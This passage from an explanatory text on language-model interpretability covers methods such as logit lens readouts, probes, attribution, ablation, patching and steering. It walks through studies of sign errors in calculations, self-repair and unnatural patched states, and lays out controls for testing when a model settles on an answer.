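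With "Think again" as the follow-up, the probes' score rose from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layer 3 and then stayed nearly constant. With "You are wrong", it reached only 0.58 and fell to between 0.51 and 0.55 in the later layers. "Are you sure?" produced too few changes to train a probe. The paper describes the score both as accuracy and as the predicted probability of a change. Only accuracy would measure how well the probes work, because even a good probe's predicted probabilities should average close to 0.50 on balanced data.

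Even if 0.89 is an accuracy, layer 3 is very early for the model to have worked out a maths problem and assessed its own answer. The probe may instead be using the conversation so far, since the prompt contains the model's previous answers and a model that has already switched twice may be likely to switch again. A baseline using only the turn number and the count of earlier changes would help to test this. Each question also supplies several turns, and the paper does not say whether turns from the same question were kept out of both the training and test data at once. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, has no error bars, and does not test whether a late settling layer or frequent reversals predict a change.

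Nor would a successful prediction identify the better answer. He and colleagues describe accuracy over many turns with two rates: $p_{TF}$, the chance that a right answer becomes wrong on the next turn, and $p_{FT}$, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If these rates stay constant, accuracy approaches

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}$$

With $p_{TF}$ = 20% and $p_{FT}$ = 10%, accuracy approaches 33% wherever it started. Whether a change is likely to be an improvement depends on both rates, and a probe that predicts only "change" or "no change" does not distinguish them.

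### A test that controls for difficulty, labels and datasets

To find out what a curve adds, a researcher can fit two classifiers to the same training questions. One predicts correctness from last-layer information c, such as the answer's probability, its lead, the entropy and the chosen label. The other also receives curve features x, such as the settling layer and the number of reversals. On n questions from datasets that neither classifier has encountered, the gain is

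$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ln q(y_i \mid c_i, x_i) - \ln q(y_i \mid c_i) \right]$$

where $y_i$ records whether answer i was right and q is the probability that each classifier gives to that outcome. A gain clearly above zero means that the curve improves on final confidence. To check that the improvement does not come just from having more inputs, the researcher should also try adding an equal number of extra last-layer logits in place of the curve.

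Holding out whole datasets matters because a measure can work on one kind of question and fail on another. *LLM Microscope* also measured how much each multilayer perceptron changes the lens distribution. The measure predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77, but never exceeded 0.56 on MMLU, even with classifiers trained on MMLU. *LLM Microscope* compares earlier layers with the last one but trains and tests within the same dataset. Damirchi and colleagues test on new datasets but do not include final confidence as a baseline. Neither study therefore shows that adding curves to final confidence improves predictions on new datasets.

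Because default answers can cause reversals, the researcher should also compare right and wrong uses of the same label, such as "False".

Difficulty is harder to control for, because easy questions may produce both early leads and right answers. A researcher can use questions that the model answers correctly under some option orders and incorrectly under others. If the model correctly chooses Canberra in 14 of the 24 orders, the researcher can compare those curves with the other ten, matching them for final confidence and for the letter chosen. If the chosen answer still settles earlier when it is Canberra, and the same holds across many such questions, difficulty cannot be the reason.

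## Testing whether a readout shows the mechanism

If "B" leads by more than noise from layer 20 through to the output on the Canberra prompt, and this holds for every order of the options, then the answer is readable at those layers. Explaining the mechanism also requires identifying which attention heads and multilayer perceptrons put the answer there, and what later layers do with it.

Four methods help to establish these two things: direct logit attribution, ablation, patching and steering. Each can mislead without suitable controls.

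### Attribution, ablation, patching and steering

Direct logit attribution divides the final lead among the components that wrote it, which is possible because the final hidden state is a sum. If c is the vector that one head or multilayer perceptron added at the answer position, its share of the lead of "B" over "A" is

$$D_c = \frac{(w_B - w_A) \cdot (\gamma \odot c)}{r}$$

Here γ is the gain of the final normalisation and r is the root mean square of the final hidden state. The shares of the starting vector and all the components add up to the lead. If "B" ends 5 logits ahead and a head in layer 24 has a share of 3, that head contributed most of the lead.

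The shares count only what a component writes directly to the output, so they omit any effect a head has through a later multilayer perceptron. Attribution also doesn't show what would happen without the component.

Ablation tests whether a readout shows the mechanism by removing a component's output and running the rest of the model. Researchers set the output to zero or replace it with either its average over many prompts or its value on a randomly chosen prompt. Any removal disturbs the model somewhat, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random components.

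Patching, by contrast, uses a second prompt chosen to differ from the first in one respect. One control copies activations from a prompt with the same answer, which should change the output little. Another makes the original copy at a layer or position that should be unimportant under the hypothesis.

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state or a layer's output, or subtracts one. A steering experiment needs random vectors of matched strength as controls, and tests at other layers and on correct answers. A vector that repairs errors but also breaks correct answers does not represent "this is a mistake".

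### Where five models write a wrong sign

Agarwal and colleagues used all four methods to test whether finding where a model writes an answer also shows how to change it. They studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then continues correctly. In one determinant, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus and got 323 instead of 83. They tested five models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, and collected 3,253 cases, of which 1,528 were sign errors and 1,725 were correct solutions. They used 1,000 cases to choose which layers to test and kept the other 2,253 for the tests.

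They fed each model its own written solution up to the token before the sign. At every layer, they used the logit lens to measure how far the logit of the sign the model had written exceeded that of the other sign. They counted a case as confirmed if this lead was at least 2 logits at the last layer. Depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100% of confirmed errors. It mostly peaked late for correct signs too, so a late peak does not indicate an error.

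Some early peaks had little to do with the calculation. In Qwen, 28 determinant errors peaked before the first layer had run. The token at that position was usually "})", the end of a formula, whose starting vector favours a minus by 4.87 logits. The lead then collapsed and returned permanently only near the end of the network. Gemma-3-27B seemed to copy nearby minus signs in layers 5 to 13. Of its 33 early-peaking determinant errors, 17 settled only in the last quarter of the layers and 16 earlier. Across the five models, 26 of the 703 confirmed determinant errors both peaked and settled before the last quarter.

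The researchers call these 26 the genuinely early commitments, but the true number may be higher. They checked the settling layer only when the lead peaked early, and a lead that starts halfway through the network and keeps growing peaks late. In Phi-4, the median lead on determinant errors was already 4.2 logits at half depth and 11.9 at three-quarters depth, so many of those errors had probably settled before the last quarter of the network.

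The rule for confirming cases also favours late peaks, because it keeps only curves that end high. In a preregistered check of every held-out error, Mistral-Small's lead peaked late in 52% of determinant errors and 56% of integration errors. Among confirmed errors, the figure was 95% for both tasks.

### Which layers the sign depends on

Attribution assigned most of the credit to multilayer perceptrons in a few late layers, but these layers worked in different ways. Qwen's layer 75 pushed towards a minus even when the model wrote a plus, and the researchers call such a layer a stamp. Llama-3.3-70B's layer 79 supported whichever sign the model wrote, and they call this kind an amplifier.

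Ablation showed that attribution can overstate or understate a component's effect. One head in Phi-4 had a larger share of the lead than any multilayer perceptron, yet removing it had little effect, and even that effect disappeared when the test was repeated. Two heads in Gemma had shares near zero, but removing either one changed the lead on held-out integration errors by about half a logit. Those heads must have acted through later components.

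The researchers next ablated the multilayer perceptrons in the chosen layers. The table shows the average change in the wrong sign's lead, in logits, on held-out determinant errors.

| Model | Strongest single layer | Chosen layers together | Five random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |
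| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |

In Llama and Qwen, removing the chosen layers together had a far larger effect than removing any one of them or a random set. In Phi-4, removing random layers had a larger effect than removing the chosen ones. The paper describes this ablation both as removing only the part of each output that separates the signs and as replacing the whole output with its average, so anyone repeating it should check the code to see which was done.

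### Subtracting the minus direction

For steering, Agarwal and colleagues took the difference between the unembedding rows for minus and plus, weighted it by the final gain, and scaled it to length 1. They then subtracted this direction d from the outputs of two late layers:

$$c' = c - \alpha \, (c \cdot d)\, d$$

Subtraction at α = 1 removes the output's component along d, and at α = 3 it reverses that component and doubles its size. The table compares the share of confirmed errors that have late peaks with the number of held-out error cases in which subtraction at α = 3 turned a minus into a plus.

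| Model | Late peaks, determinants | Late peaks, integration | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 70% | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 95% | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 100% | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 97% | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 100% | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

Phi-4 had the most consistently late peaks and was the hardest to steer. The subtraction lowered the wrong sign's lead on determinants by an average of 8.8 logits in Phi-4, compared with 4.5 in Llama, but this effect doesn't show up in a count of flips. The wrong sign's median lead in Phi-4 was 17.8 logits, and about 15 layers contributed to it. The two steered layers supplied only about a fifth of the multilayer perceptrons' support for the wrong sign.

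A random direction of matched strength flipped only 1 of 923 cases across both batches. In Llama, subtracting the tested direction broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction represents "minus" and does not separate wrong signs from right ones. In Mistral-Small, the same subtraction also broke 42 of 53 correct plus signs, so the high flip counts in that model are weak evidence of a specific effect.

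Of the 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, including the check on the prediction that steering would fail in Phi-4. The researchers added Llama's steering check later and labelled it exploratory. Four of the six failed checks were in Gemma, where the layers chosen in advance were not the strongest.

### How far the interventions support a late decision

Lenses work best on late layers, so they can miss a sign that earlier layers store along other directions. The steering experiment cannot rule this out, because it subtracts the same direction that the logit lens reads. Subtracting it at middle layers had almost no effect, but this would also happen if those layers stored the sign along other directions.

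Some of the steering effect also follows from the design. Layer 79 is Llama's last layer, so only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Subtracting the minus direction there lowers the minus score directly, without any later layer using the sign. A random direction is almost orthogonal to the minus direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it can hardly change the two scores in this way. The random-direction control therefore rules out general disturbance as the cause, but it doesn't show that later layers use the minus direction.

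Patching depends less on the choice of direction because it replaces a component's whole output. When the researchers copied the average output from error cases into correct determinant runs in Llama, the written sign's lead fell by 3.09 logits at layer 79 and by only 0.25 at layer 30. This supports the idea that late layers write the sign. However, each copy replaced only one multilayer perceptron's output and left everything already in the residual stream unchanged, including at earlier positions, where the sign might also be present. The study did not repeat its readout with a tuned lens or a probe. Doing so would help show whether the sign is present before the late layers, as would copying whole hidden states at middle layers.

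The study also shows why the source of a patch matters. Copying the average output from correct runs into error runs at Llama's layer 79 flipped 27 of 189 signs, but this was not clear evidence of a repair because the correct runs contained a different mix of plus and minus signs. When the sources were matched for the written sign, the patch flipped only 8, and the wrong sign's lead rose on average.

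### Why removing a component may change nothing

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could teach it to cope with missing parts. They also found that late multilayer perceptrons lower the score of the leading token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to individual attention heads and a wide range of text. It found self-repair in the later layers of several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. A small set of neurons that erase earlier outputs explained part of the self-repair.

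Suppose a head adds 3 logits to the lead of "B", and a later multilayer perceptron responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the head removes both changes, so the lead falls by only 1. Attribution correctly gives 3, the amount the head writes, and ablation correctly gives 1, the head's net effect. If the perceptron subtracted all 3, ablating the head would not change the lead, even though the head writes the letter.

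Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition is already at work in the intact model and does not switch on after damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and changed the activation of the neurons that mattered most for the verdict. On their scale, a dose λ of 1 keeps a neuron's normal value, 0 sets it halfway between its values on a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. They modelled the contribution of a later component r as a straight line:

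$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the signal. For example, with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, it contributes −1.5 in the intact model and +0.5 at a dose of 0. It would look like a backup that had switched on, although the same formula gives both values.

Of the 81 testable later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at the half doses well. All the models were tested on one task at one token position, but seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small that followed the rule on another task also opposed the signal.

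Two ways of "removing" a neuron can give different results because they change its activation by different amounts, which can be measured on the same scale. Suppose the activation is 10 on the true statement and 6 on the false one. Replacing it with 8 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between the statements. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4, far beyond the false statement's −1.

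Replacing a component's output with its average can also leave a signal in place. Agarwal and colleagues did this to Phi-4's 15 most credited multilayer perceptrons, and the wrong sign's lead on determinants fell by only 1.34 logits. They attribute the small drop to redundancy, but about 88% of Phi-4's errors were minus signs, so a mean taken over those cases would push towards minus. An ablation that has no effect is stronger evidence that a component is irrelevant if the result holds at several ablation strengths, in combination with other components, and without later components changing to compensate.

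### Patches that create unnatural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof that patching part of a state can produce a state the model never reaches. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 from the centre.

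An unusual hidden state created by patching is harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. But the patch may produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that normal inputs never use, in which case the result doesn't show how the model normally reaches that answer. Copying a whole hidden state avoids mixing coordinates from different states, but the copied state can still form an unusual combination with the states at other positions.

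In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters to see whether researchers could detect this problem. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". On this task, two common measures of how far a patched state is from normal states were worse than chance at identifying successes that came from a planted pathway, with AUCs from 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading patches therefore tended to look more normal than the genuine ones.

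Searching for a direction that produces the desired answer is especially risky. When Liu and Chen ran such a search with the planted pathways present, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways, except for one kind designed to keep every neuron within its usual range. The directions for an option's place and letter in *MIB* also came from a search for a desired behaviour, so they need the same scrutiny.

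Full copies of hidden states did better. In unmodified models, no successful copy relied on neurons that were outside their normal range by more than the test's threshold. The test detected 80 to 94% of misleading successes when the planted pathway pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when it used an unusual combination of normal values, so it cannot rule out the second kind of pathway.

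Another control is to compare interventions at adjacent token positions, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did in Gemma 3. The interventions moved the hidden states a similar distance from normal at both positions but affected the model's stated confidence very differently, so general disruption would not explain the difference.

### Testing "the model settled on B by layer 20"

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes evidence for a mechanism as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the mechanism preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The Canberra prompt shows how a researcher could build such evidence for a single claim.

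The researcher first tests the readout by fixing the layer, the lens and the noise threshold on one set of questions and applying them to another. On the Canberra prompt, "B" should stay ahead from layer 20 to the output, and a second readout, such as a probe for the model's answer, should give the same result. If "B" loses the lead after layer 20, the readout contradicts the claim.

To test whether later layers use the state behind a lasting lead, the researcher writes a second prompt with Sydney and Canberra swapped, so that the model answers "A". The researcher first copies the second prompt's states after layer 20, at every position, into the original run. This must produce "A", because the later layers then receive only states from the second prompt, so any other result indicates a bug. The researcher then makes two partial copies in separate runs, one of only the state at the final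 bracket and one of only the states at the positions before it. In both runs, the state at the bracket and the earlier states come from prompts with different answers.

| Output after copying only the bracket | Output after copying only earlier positions | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | "B" | The letter follows the bracket's state, which supports the claim |
| "B" | "A" | Later layers still take the letter from earlier positions, so the claim fails |
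| "A" | "A" | Neither source decides the letter alone, and a preference for "A" may break the tie |
| "B" | "B" | Neither source decides the letter alone, and a preference for "B" may break the tie |

Even the result in the top row leaves open whether the bracket's state holds the option's place or its letter. Another source prompt can separate these possibilities. It asks for Australia's largest city and lists (A) Perth, (B) Melbourne, (D) Sydney and (C) Canberra, so the right answer is the third option, with the letter "D". The researcher copies only the bracket's state after layer 20 into the original Canberra run:

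- If the output is "D", the state contained the letter.
- If it is "C", the state contained the third place, which belongs to Melbourne in the original prompt.
- If it is "A", the state contained Sydney, or the fact that the question was about size.
- If it stays "B", the copy did not change the choice.

Only "D" supports the claim that the model had selected a letter. With "C" or "A", the model may have selected an option by layer 20 but not yet the letter to output.

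To identify the components behind the lead, the researcher attributes the lens reading at layer 20 to the heads and multilayer perceptrons in the first 20 layers, then ablates the largest contributors at several strengths. If the final lead falls much further than it does when random sets of components are ablated, the output depends on what the largest contributors wrote. If the lead falls at layer 20 but not at the output, later layers may have compensated, or they may never have used that lead. Repeating the ablation with later components held at their original outputs can help separate these explanations. If the final lead now drops, the later components may have been compensating, but the drop could also be the direct effect of the missing vector, so the researcher should subtract the effect that attribution predicts.

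The copies also need controls. Copying in a bracket state from another question whose answer is "B" should leave the output unchanged, and copying the state at the token before the bracket shows whether the effect is specific to that position. The researcher should repeat the tests on held-out questions, including ones the model gets wrong, and report how many show the pattern. Repeating the copies after every layer shows the earliest layer at which the bracket state determines the answer letter. If that is layer 14, the claim about layer 20 is still true, but the model settled on its answer six layers earlier.
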